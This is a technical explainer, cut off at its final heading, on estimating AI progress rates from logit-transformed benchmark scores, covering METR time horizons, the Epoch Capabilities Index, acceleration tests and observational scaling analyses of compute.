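After correcting the scores for guessing and faulty items, an analyst can estimate the rate of progress with a single regression. Comparing two rates is harder. Rates from two periods on the same benchmark share a unit, so their ratio is valid if the assumed curve has the right shape. Rates from different benchmarks have different units unless the benchmarks have the same discrimination.

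### Fitting a line on one benchmark

The fitted line is x = x₀ + βt, where x is a model's corrected logit, t its release date in years, and β the rate in logits per year. Ordinary least squares gives

β = Σ(tᵢ−t̄)(xᵢ−x̄) / Σ(tᵢ−t̄)²

where t̄ and x̄ are averages over the models. The standard error of β is s/√Σ(tᵢ−t̄)², where s is the typical distance of a model from the line. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, or slightly more with few models. The precision therefore depends as much on the length of the period as on the number of models.

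The analyst also has to choose which models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis with four choices: models that set a record on release, the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily score interpolated between records. Interpolation prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

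To test whether the rate changed at a date τ, the analyst adds a term that is zero before τ and grows steadily afterwards:

x = x₀ + βt + δ·max(0, t−τ)

The rate is β before τ and β+δ after it, so progress sped up if δ is clearly above zero.

### A worked example with METR's task suite

Epoch AI has published dated average scores on METR's suite of software tasks. These are the models that set a record from GPT-4 onwards:

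| Model | Release date | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 36% | −0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 40% | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 48% | −0.08 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 49% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | 53% | 0.12 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60% | 0.41 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 65% | 0.62 |
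| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 67% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 70% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 72% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 75% | 1.10 |

A straight line through the logits rises by 0.64 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.75. A straight line through the accuracies rises by 15.3 percentage points a year, with an interval of 12.9 to 17.7. Both lines have an R² of 0.95, so the fit doesn't favour either scale.

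The logits fall below the fitted line in the middle of the period and above it at the ends. GPT-4 is 0.22 above, o1-preview 0.21 below and Claude Opus 4.5 0.16 above, which suggests that progress sped up. A natural date for the change is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate is 0.41 logits a year before that date and 0.88 after. The 95% interval for the increase, δ, is 0.30 to 0.64, and the ratio of the two rates is 2.1, with an interval of about 1.6 to 2.9.

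That interval is too narrow. Its calculation assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent, but record scores can only rise, and all the models attempted the same tasks. The early rate also depends heavily on GPT-4, and the ratio drops to 1.8 without it. If the analyst searches for the break date that fits best, the ordinary interval understates the uncertainty even more, because the search tends to pick dates where chance exaggerates the change. A bootstrap corrects for this by drawing many new datasets from the original models at random, with repeats allowed, and running the whole search again on each.

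### Comparing two periods

When both rates come from the same benchmark, its discrimination, *a*, cancels out of their ratio, because doubling *a* doubles both rates. A different curve between ability and score can change the ratio, though. The next table repeats the analysis on three scales. The last column adds GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored 10% and 16%.

| Scale | Yearly rate before September 2024 | Yearly rate after | Ratio | Ratio with GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
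|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10.3 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Logits | 0.41 | 0.88 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Doublings of time horizon | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The three scales nearly agree between 36% and 75%, because in that range the logit is almost a straight line and METR's score rises steadily with the logarithm of the time horizon. They disagree widely over the longer period. Early progress looks slow in points because the score rose by less than 4 points per doubling of the time horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (26 points over about seven doublings), compared with almost 7 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The 1.4 in the last row agrees with Epoch AI's own estimate of a 40% speed-up in time horizons, which it dates to October 2024.

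The ratio between two growth rates also depends on how a source expresses growth. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The yearly multiple has more than tripled, but the growth rate on a log scale has risen by a factor of about 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3).

### Comparing two benchmarks

If ability grows by *g* units per year, the score on a benchmark with discrimination *a* rises by β = *ag* logits per year. For example, if scores rise by 1.2 logits per year on a mathematics benchmark and 0.6 on a coding benchmark, mathematical ability is growing twice as fast as coding ability if the benchmarks have equal discrimination, but at the same rate if the mathematics benchmark has twice the discrimination. Dividing each benchmark's β by its *a* gives *g* in a common unit.

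Estimating the benchmarks' discriminations, a, from the trend itself assumes the answer. If logits on both benchmarks rise steadily over time, plotting successive models' logits on one benchmark against their logits on the other gives a line whose slope is the ratio of the two rates, 1.2 to 0.6. Treating that slope as the ratio of discriminations and dividing the faster rate by it makes the rates equal, whether or not the two abilities grew at the same speed. Estimates that avoid this circularity could come from repeated runs on items with known human completion times, or from models of different sizes released at about the same time.

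Another solution is to express gains in months of progress, by dividing each benchmark's gain by its own rate in a reference period:

months = 12 × gain in logits / reference rate in logits per year

Suppose that both benchmarks improve faster in the year after the reference period:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate, logits per year | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gain in the following year, logits | 1.8 | 1.2 |
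| Gain in months of progress | 18 | 24 |

Mathematics gained more logits than coding, but coding sped up more relative to its reference rate. Dividing the gain by the reference rate cancels the benchmark's discrimination, which multiplies both. The disadvantage is that every benchmark, by definition, gains exactly 12 months a year during the reference period. Months of progress can therefore show which subject sped up more, or how far one developer trails another, but not which subject was advancing faster during that period.

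On METR's suite, the record rose by 1.14 logits from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. That rise took 14 months. At the earlier rate of 0.41 logits a year, it would have taken 33 months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough for comparisons over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale. It uses the model of Ho and colleagues, in which the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

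score = logistic(a_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues estimated all of them together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two models score 88% and 95% on an old benchmark, a gap of one logit, which counts as 10 points of capability. On a new benchmark the same models score 18% and 50%, a gap of 1.5 logits, so the fit gives the new benchmark a slope 1.5 times as steep. If a third model scores 82% on the new benchmark, it is 1.5 logits ahead of the second model and gets another 10 points, even though the old benchmark can no longer measure the improvement.

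Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The linearity comes from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve in the same capability, so the index is an interval scale only if that assumption holds. Because the size of a point is arbitrary, only relative changes in slope are meaningful.

The best outside check on the linearity claim is the comparison with time horizons. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, a closer fit than for logits on GPQA Diamond alone. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. These results support the claim if each doubling is an equal step in ability.

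The index can't show which subject has advanced fastest. Because it gives each model a single capability score, a benchmark on which scores rise quickly simply gets a steep slope. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but scales them all to the level of the general index. These separate indexes show whether a model is unusually strong in a subject relative to its general level.

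Epoch AI refits the index as new scores arrive, so a model's value can change even if that model has no new results. OpenAI's o3-pro had 148.8 points in the data for Epoch AI's analysis of trends up to December 2025, and 147.5 in the September 2026 data. The values used for a trend should therefore all come from one version of the index.

A larger revision came in late 2026, when Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Stewart gives the example that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. For models stronger than GPT-4, the revision moved scores by only about one point on average. The difficulty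 with perfect scores remains. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the values depend on the number that replaces 100%. That is plausible, since the logit of a perfect score also depends on that number.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI used the index to test whether progress had sped up. Its data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record on release. It tried 5,000 break dates, fitted two connected lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

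Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using criteria that penalise extra parameters. The Akaike criterion favoured two lines by an evidence ratio of 13.5, and a stricter Bayesian criterion favoured them by 5.7. Two lines scored better in about 90% of bootstrap samples on the Akaike criterion and 80% on the Bayesian one. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but its size is very uncertain. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve against the two lines in this analysis.

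In simulations, Epoch AI detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. The 17-month interval for the 2024 break suggests that real accelerations are harder to date. The simulations had a single break, but real progress may be more gradual or include jumps.

A jump could also explain why the best-fitting date for the break is five months before the first reasoning models. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet will therefore place the break well before those models appeared, even if nothing unusual happened in the spring.

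### Steeper benchmarks and the index

In an analysis posted on the EA Forum in 2026, the estimated discrimination of newer benchmarks was about 1.5 times that of older ones. If the index doesn't account for this, the shift to newer benchmarks could produce the bend in 2024 even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

In the example with two benchmarks, the third model gained 1.5 logits on the new benchmark and rose by 10 points. If the fit had wrongly given the new benchmark the old one's slope, the same result would have counted as 15 points. An error of this size in all the newer benchmarks would make steady progress look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. If Epoch AI's ratio of 1.85 included such an error, correcting it would reduce the ratio to 1.23 and remove almost three quarters of the speed-up.

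Epoch AI's index is designed to prevent this by giving every benchmark its own slope, but the data may not determine those slopes well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index includes old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, which helps to connect the two eras. But models tested on both old and new benchmarks tend to score near the ceiling on the old ones, where a few faulty items can distort a logit, and near zero on the new ones. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Poorly measured slopes can also bias the index in the other direction, because a fit that made the newer benchmarks too steep would understate recent progress and hide part of an acceleration.

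Measures that don't depend on joining benchmarks are a better test. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from individual questions, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and measured its errors over the following six months, which penalizes overfitting, then added one more model and repeated the test.

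On the first three measures, two lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

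These checks weaken the objection without refuting it. METR's time horizon shows a speed-up on a single suite of tasks, which doesn't require linking separate benchmarks. The mathematics index is a less independent check because it combines older school-level problems with FrontierMath and so also has to link easy and hard tests, although it estimates a slope for every question. WeirdML V2 has no such links and shows no acceleration. The three measures that accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. All four results are consistent with a real acceleration in these subjects that the index somewhat exaggerates or understates. Showing an acceleration of the same size in every subject would take more evidence.

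### Recent records and Anthropic's progress

Stewart reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to reasoning models up to June, predicts about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for a new record. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend, and its score is at the top of the interval. The comparison is approximate because the trend predates the Bayesian revision. One high score is also weak evidence that the slope has changed again.

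METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and studied scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, including those of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period starts at about the time Epoch AI's index began rising faster, so this would be a second acceleration.

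Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval, so the choice of method matters more here than the scatter of the scores. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 comes from an error in the baseline.

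As in 2024, a jump can look like a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit well with a one-off jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The distinction matters for forecasts. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the jump may be temporary if it came from an unusually large amount of training compute. It also warns that Anthropic may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

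METR disagrees about the role of compute. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

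The public index allows a rough check on the timing. In the Epoch AI data, the record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, or 12.8 points a year. It then reached 162.5 in June 2026, or 18.2 points a year. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, the same ratio as METR's figure for all developers. Ending the second period with Fable 5.2's score of 174 instead raises the ratio to 1.7. Both ratios are uncertain because the June score could be off by about 3 points either way, which over eight months would change the yearly rate by 4.5 points.

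## Log-odds in observational scaling analyses

Scores and dates alone can't show whether progress comes from more compute or from better training methods. Observational scaling analyses address this question by relating the scores of released models to the compute that went into training them. Many assume that the logit x of a score rises in a straight line with log compute:

x = α + β·log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute, and β is the rate in logits per tenfold increase in C. Researchers usually estimate C as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens of training text.

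### From logits to effective compute

The slope β also converts a difference in logits into a difference in compute. Suppose a new model has the same compute as an old one but scores δ logits higher. To gain δ logits from scale alone, the old model's developer would have needed M times as much compute, where β·log₁₀(M) = δ. Therefore

M = 10^(δ/β)

Analysts call M the gain in effective compute. If β is 0.8, a gain of 0.8 logits corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute, and 1.6 logits to a hundredfold increase.

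Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied an early version of this conversion to ImageNet. They modelled accuracy as the product of two logistic curves, one for compute and one for training data. Each year added 0.159 to the input of the compute curve, and each unit of the natural logarithm of compute added 0.154. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every eight months. They reported nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

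A simpler method picks one score and tracks how much compute successive models need to reach it. An earlier study did this with the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that such estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Fitting a curve to all the scores avoids choosing a target, but it usually does so by assuming that M is the same at every score.

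### Predicting a task from other benchmarks

Developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, so a single line relating compute to performance across all their models fits badly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead relates compute to a few general capabilities, and those capabilities to performance on the task being predicted. It uses scores for 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills.

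They first reduced these scores to three numbers per model with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

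Next, they related the components to compute. Within each family f, they assumed that a model's components S follow a straight line in log compute:

S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f

For the first component, the line had an R² above 0.9 in every family compared. The slope and intercept differ between families, which allows for differences in efficiency.

The logit enters in the third step, where a logistic curve connects the components to the target task:

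accuracy = 1/(1+e^(−P)), with P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

They also allowed the curve to start above zero, but in most of their experiments the best fit started at zero.

The last step expresses P in a more familiar unit. For Llama 2 models, P is approximately w·log₁₀(C) + b. Solving for C gives the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same P:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P − b)/w

For GSM8K math problems, with models reasoning step by step, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53 when compute is measured in units of 10²¹ operations. Llama 2 7B used 84 such units, which gives P = −1.60 and a predicted accuracy of 17%. A model from another family with a predicted accuracy of 50% has P = 0. Its equivalent compute is 10^(5.53/2.04), or about 510 units, six times as much as Llama 2 7B's, regardless of how much compute its developer actually used.

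The value of a logit in compute varies widely between tasks, as the slopes fitted by Ruan and colleagues show:

| Task | Logits per tenfold compute | Compute factor for one logit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answering directly | 1.09 | 8.3 |
| GSM8K, reasoning step by step | 2.04 | 3.1 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 2.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 1.5 |

The first two rows use the same problems, so a logit can depend on how models answer as well as on what the benchmark contains.

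The method uses raw accuracies for the standard benchmarks but logits for the target, so five extra points on MMLU add the same number of logits to the prediction whether the model starts at 40% or 85%. The components also can't rise linearly with log compute forever, because they are sums of scores that stop at 100%. The linear relationship can only hold over the range in which enough of the benchmarks still separate the models.

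### How well the predictions held up

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. In the standard test, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the other 30. The targets included tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump at a certain scale. With many models plotted, performance on these tasks followed a steep but smooth S-shaped curve. When they varied the cutoff between weaker and stronger models, predictions from the three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in 7 of 8 comparisons on these tasks.

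On two benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks, they held out the best 10% of models and accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models that scored more than 10 points lower. The method did less well on a phonetic transcription task, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts remained reasonable, though somewhat off for GSM8K with direct answers. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing models, because they fixed the formulas before the new scores existed. But all the models in these tests are now more than two years old, and the study did not cover the extensive test-time computation that today's reasoning models rely on.

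Later studies questioned what the components measure. Kearns applied the method to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that the main component was largely a stand-in for model size. Principal component analysis also treats measurement error as signal. Kearns proposed a model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. This model predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

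Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in their data, but that only the first clearly rose with training compute. The other two probably reflect choices such as the mix of training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also models the capabilities behind correlated scores, and allows for systematic differences between model families because leaving them out can make predictions less accurate.

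Predicting accuracy directly from scale can fail even when researchers train the models themselves, which avoids differences between developers. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models and used them to predict the scores of two much larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave average errors of more than 30 points. Predicting the loss on the correct answers first, and then converting loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, reduced the average error to about 4 points. The researchers also warn that total compute doesn't distinguish a large model trained on little data from a small model trained on a lot, although the two may perform differently.

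### Compute, period and developer

The largest of these regressions on the logit comes from Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They wanted to know how much of the difference between models is due to compute, how much to progress shared by the whole field, and how much to the methods of particular developers. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected MMLU-Pro scores for guessing, took the logit, and fitted

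x = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The three periods are nearly equal in length, and the period effects measure shared progress relative to the first. The developer effects compare large companies with small developers. The residual is what remains unexplained for each individual model.

The slope β was 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute. Models from the last period scored 0.692 logits higher than models from the first with the same compute and the same type of developer. The gain in effective compute is therefore

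M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

Matching a model from the last period using methods from the first would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. By the same formula, Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 logits corresponds to a factor of about 60 in compute, and DeepSeek's 0.282 to a factor of 2.3.

These factors are less precise than they look. The slope has a standard error of 0.192. If the period effect stays at 0.692 and the slope moves by two standard errors in either direction, M ranges from 3.9 to 51. The middle period's effect, 0.702, is slightly larger than the last period's, which taken literally would mean shared progress stopped after the middle period. The effects may therefore partly reflect which models happened to be in the sample.

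The compute estimate for a fine-tuned model uses the token count of its base model. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models come from 211 base models, so the sample has far fewer independent values of compute than it has models. Ruan and colleagues also point out that Microsoft's Phi models learned from text that other models had generated, and that the usual estimate leaves out the compute used to generate it. This omission probably inflates Microsoft's factor of 60.

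Mertens and colleagues also take two pairs of models and split the improvement from one model to the other into its sources. The first pair consists of the best model of the first period and the best model of the last. The second consists of the first model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, and a much smaller model that later reached the same level.

| Source of change, in logits | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
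|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Corrected scores rose from 30.2% to 84.6% in the first pair, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. At 0.789 logits per tenfold increase, the growth in compute alone predicts a larger gain than the one observed. The paper's conclusion that scale drives progress at the frontier, while better methods mainly make small models stronger, is based on this result.

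The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and several other commercial models are estimates from an outside source. If the GPT-4.5 figure were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall by about 0.8 logits. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from this source and still found that scale was the largest contributor at the frontier. They obtained similar results with quarterly periods and with a smooth time trend. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

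### Checks with asymmetric curves

Because every one of these factors depends on the logit, Mertens and colleagues also tried asymmetric versions. These replace the score y with y^v before taking the log-odds:

ln(y^v/(1−y^v))

With v = 1 this is the ordinary logit. Near the ceiling, v makes almost no difference to the size of a gain. Near zero, it multiplies the gain by v. The table shows a doubling of a low score and a halving of the errors at a high one:

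| v | Gain from 5 to 10% | Gain from 85 to 92.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

A lower v thus gives less weight to progress among weak models relative to progress among strong ones. The data couldn't determine v together with the other parameters, so Mertens and colleagues set it to 0.7 and then to 1.2. The two values gave very similar results.

The check is reassuring about mild asymmetry, but it covers only a narrow family of curves, because every version assumes that the transformed score is linear in log compute from the smallest models to the largest.

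### Different slopes for small and large models

In the same study, Mertens and colleagues tested the straight line more strictly by splitting the 122 models from major developers at the median compute and fitting each half separately. If the logit were linear in log compute, the two slopes should differ only by chance. The slope was 1.096 below the median and 0.467 above it.

The standard errors are 0.240 and 0.116, so if the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error. That is fairly good evidence against a single slope, but it isn't conclusive, because the standard errors are based on at most ten developers, most of which appear in both halves.

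The effect on the compute factors is large. The last column applies the formula for M to each sample's own slope and its own effect for the last period:

| Sample | Models | Slope | Period effect | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Major, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

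Some of this range comes from the period effects, which are imprecise in the smaller samples. For the models below the median, the period effect is smaller than its standard error. But the slope alone also makes a large difference. With the period effect held at the full sample's 0.692, a slope of 1.096 gives a factor of 4.3 and a slope of 0.467 gives a factor of 30.

The lower slope also weakens the conclusion about the frontier. Compute grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. If the slope for large models applies over that whole range, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 logits gained, whereas with the higher slope it accounted for more than the entire gain. The period effect for large models, 0.8 logits, matches the remainder. Scale would still be the largest source of the gain, but shared progress would account for about a third of it.

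Why would the slope fall? One candidate is a ceiling below 100%. Mertens and colleagues corrected scores for guessing but not for faulty items. Suppose that three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 50%, 70% and 80%:

| Relative compute | Score | Logit, ceiling 100% | Logit, ceiling 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 |

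With a ceiling of 100%, the slope drops from 0.85 to 0.54, as if compute had become less useful, but with a ceiling of 85% it is almost constant at about 1.2. A long tail of very hard items can also flatten the top of the curve. An 85% ceiling is implausible because GPT-4.5's corrected score of 84.6% would almost reach it, but a ceiling between 85% and 100% could still explain part of the drop.

Errors in the compute estimates are another possible cause, because random errors in the horizontal variable of a regression flatten its slope. If the logarithm of true compute has a standard deviation of 1 among the large models, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope falls to 1/(1+0.25), or 80%, of its true value. To lower the slope from 1.096 to 0.467, the variance of the errors would have to exceed that of true compute by about a third. Errors that large seem unlikely, since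 at most 16 of the 61 large models have compute figures from the outside source.

Timing could also explain the lower slope in the upper half. If the largest models in that half tend to be the newest, the regression can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of the period. It might then attribute too little of a gain to compute and too much to shared progress, which would produce the low slope and high period effect seen there. Finally, extra compute may really have improved large models less on these questions.

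The asymmetric curves can't remove the difference in slope between weak and strong models. Setting v to 0.7 lowers the slope among weak models by at most 30% relative to that among strong ones, but equalizing the two would require a 57% reduction. Mertens and colleagues also found no significant change in the slope between periods, but a slope can be constant over time and still depend on the amount of compute.

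### Curves with free floors and ceilings

An analyst can also let the data determine where the curve starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues did this for the best performance attainable at a given level of compute, which they defined as the score that 98% of models with that compute don't exceed. Their curve is

score = y₀ + L/(1+e^(−(a+βz)))

where z is log₁₀ of training compute, y₀ is the floor, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. They fitted it to thousands of open models on six benchmarks, then checked whether models from the next period stayed within the predicted limit as often as they should.

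The average gap between the intended and the actual share of models within the limit was 2.2 percentage points for the S-shaped curve, 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve, and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The extra flexibility didn't improve the predictions. This supports an S-shaped curve, but not the plain logit, because the curve's floor and ceiling were free parameters. The test covered only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so it provides no evidence about extrapolation.

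Floors matter most when small models score close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at twelve levels of compute. On GSM8K, every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations gets 0.5 to 2% right. On the logit scale those scores span 1.4 units, from −5.3 to −3.9, but the differences contain little information about ability. A plain logistic curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model, which used 10²³ operations and got 25.9%. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

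The plain curve can also overestimate accuracy. When fitted to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

The remedy is to make the benchmark easier by degrees. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with words hidden at random. In a third method, a stronger model influenced the choice of each word. They then fitted one curve to all levels of help H and all levels of scale C, measured as the logarithm of compute or of model size:

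accuracy = max(F, L + (A−L)/(1+e^(−(β₁C+β₂H+β₃))))

Scores stay at the floor F until a model is strong enough to improve on it. L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped part. With L = F = 0 and A = 1, the formula gives the ordinary logistic curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The median error across model families and benchmarks was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the plain logistic curve. The third method, fitted only to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. The better formula helps, but much of the improvement comes from the additional measurements, because the helped scores distinguish small models whose ordinary scores don't differ. The forecasts also need several training runs per level of compute. With only one, the average error of the third method on Delphi rose from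 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Published scores rarely include results with partial solutions, so most observational studies can't use this technique. They can still avoid using scores at the floor to estimate the slope.

### Comparing two benchmarks to look for contamination

If the logits of two benchmarks both rise in a straight line with log compute, they also follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. AIME 2025 became public on 6 February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on it. The older MATH-500 was available to all of them. The regression was

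logit(AIME 2025) = α + β·logit(MATH-500) + γ·(released after AIME 2025)

A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. Zhang and colleagues estimated a positive γ (two-sided p = 0.15) using 90 models and only the range of MATH-500 scores found in both groups. They conclude that there is no clear sign of contamination but that a modest effect remains possible.

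A test of this size could easily miss such an effect. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a single run that scores 50% has a standard error of 0.37 logits. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, since training on competition-style problems could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores even if no questions had leaked.

The link can also bias γ. If MATH-500 has a few faulty items, the logit understates the ability of models near the benchmark's ceiling, so those models seem to do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Later models tend to be stronger, so γ would include part of this excess. Random errors in the MATH-500 scores bias γ in the same direction because they shrink β, so the model attributes some of the later models' greater ability to γ.

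### How errors in the link affect compute factors

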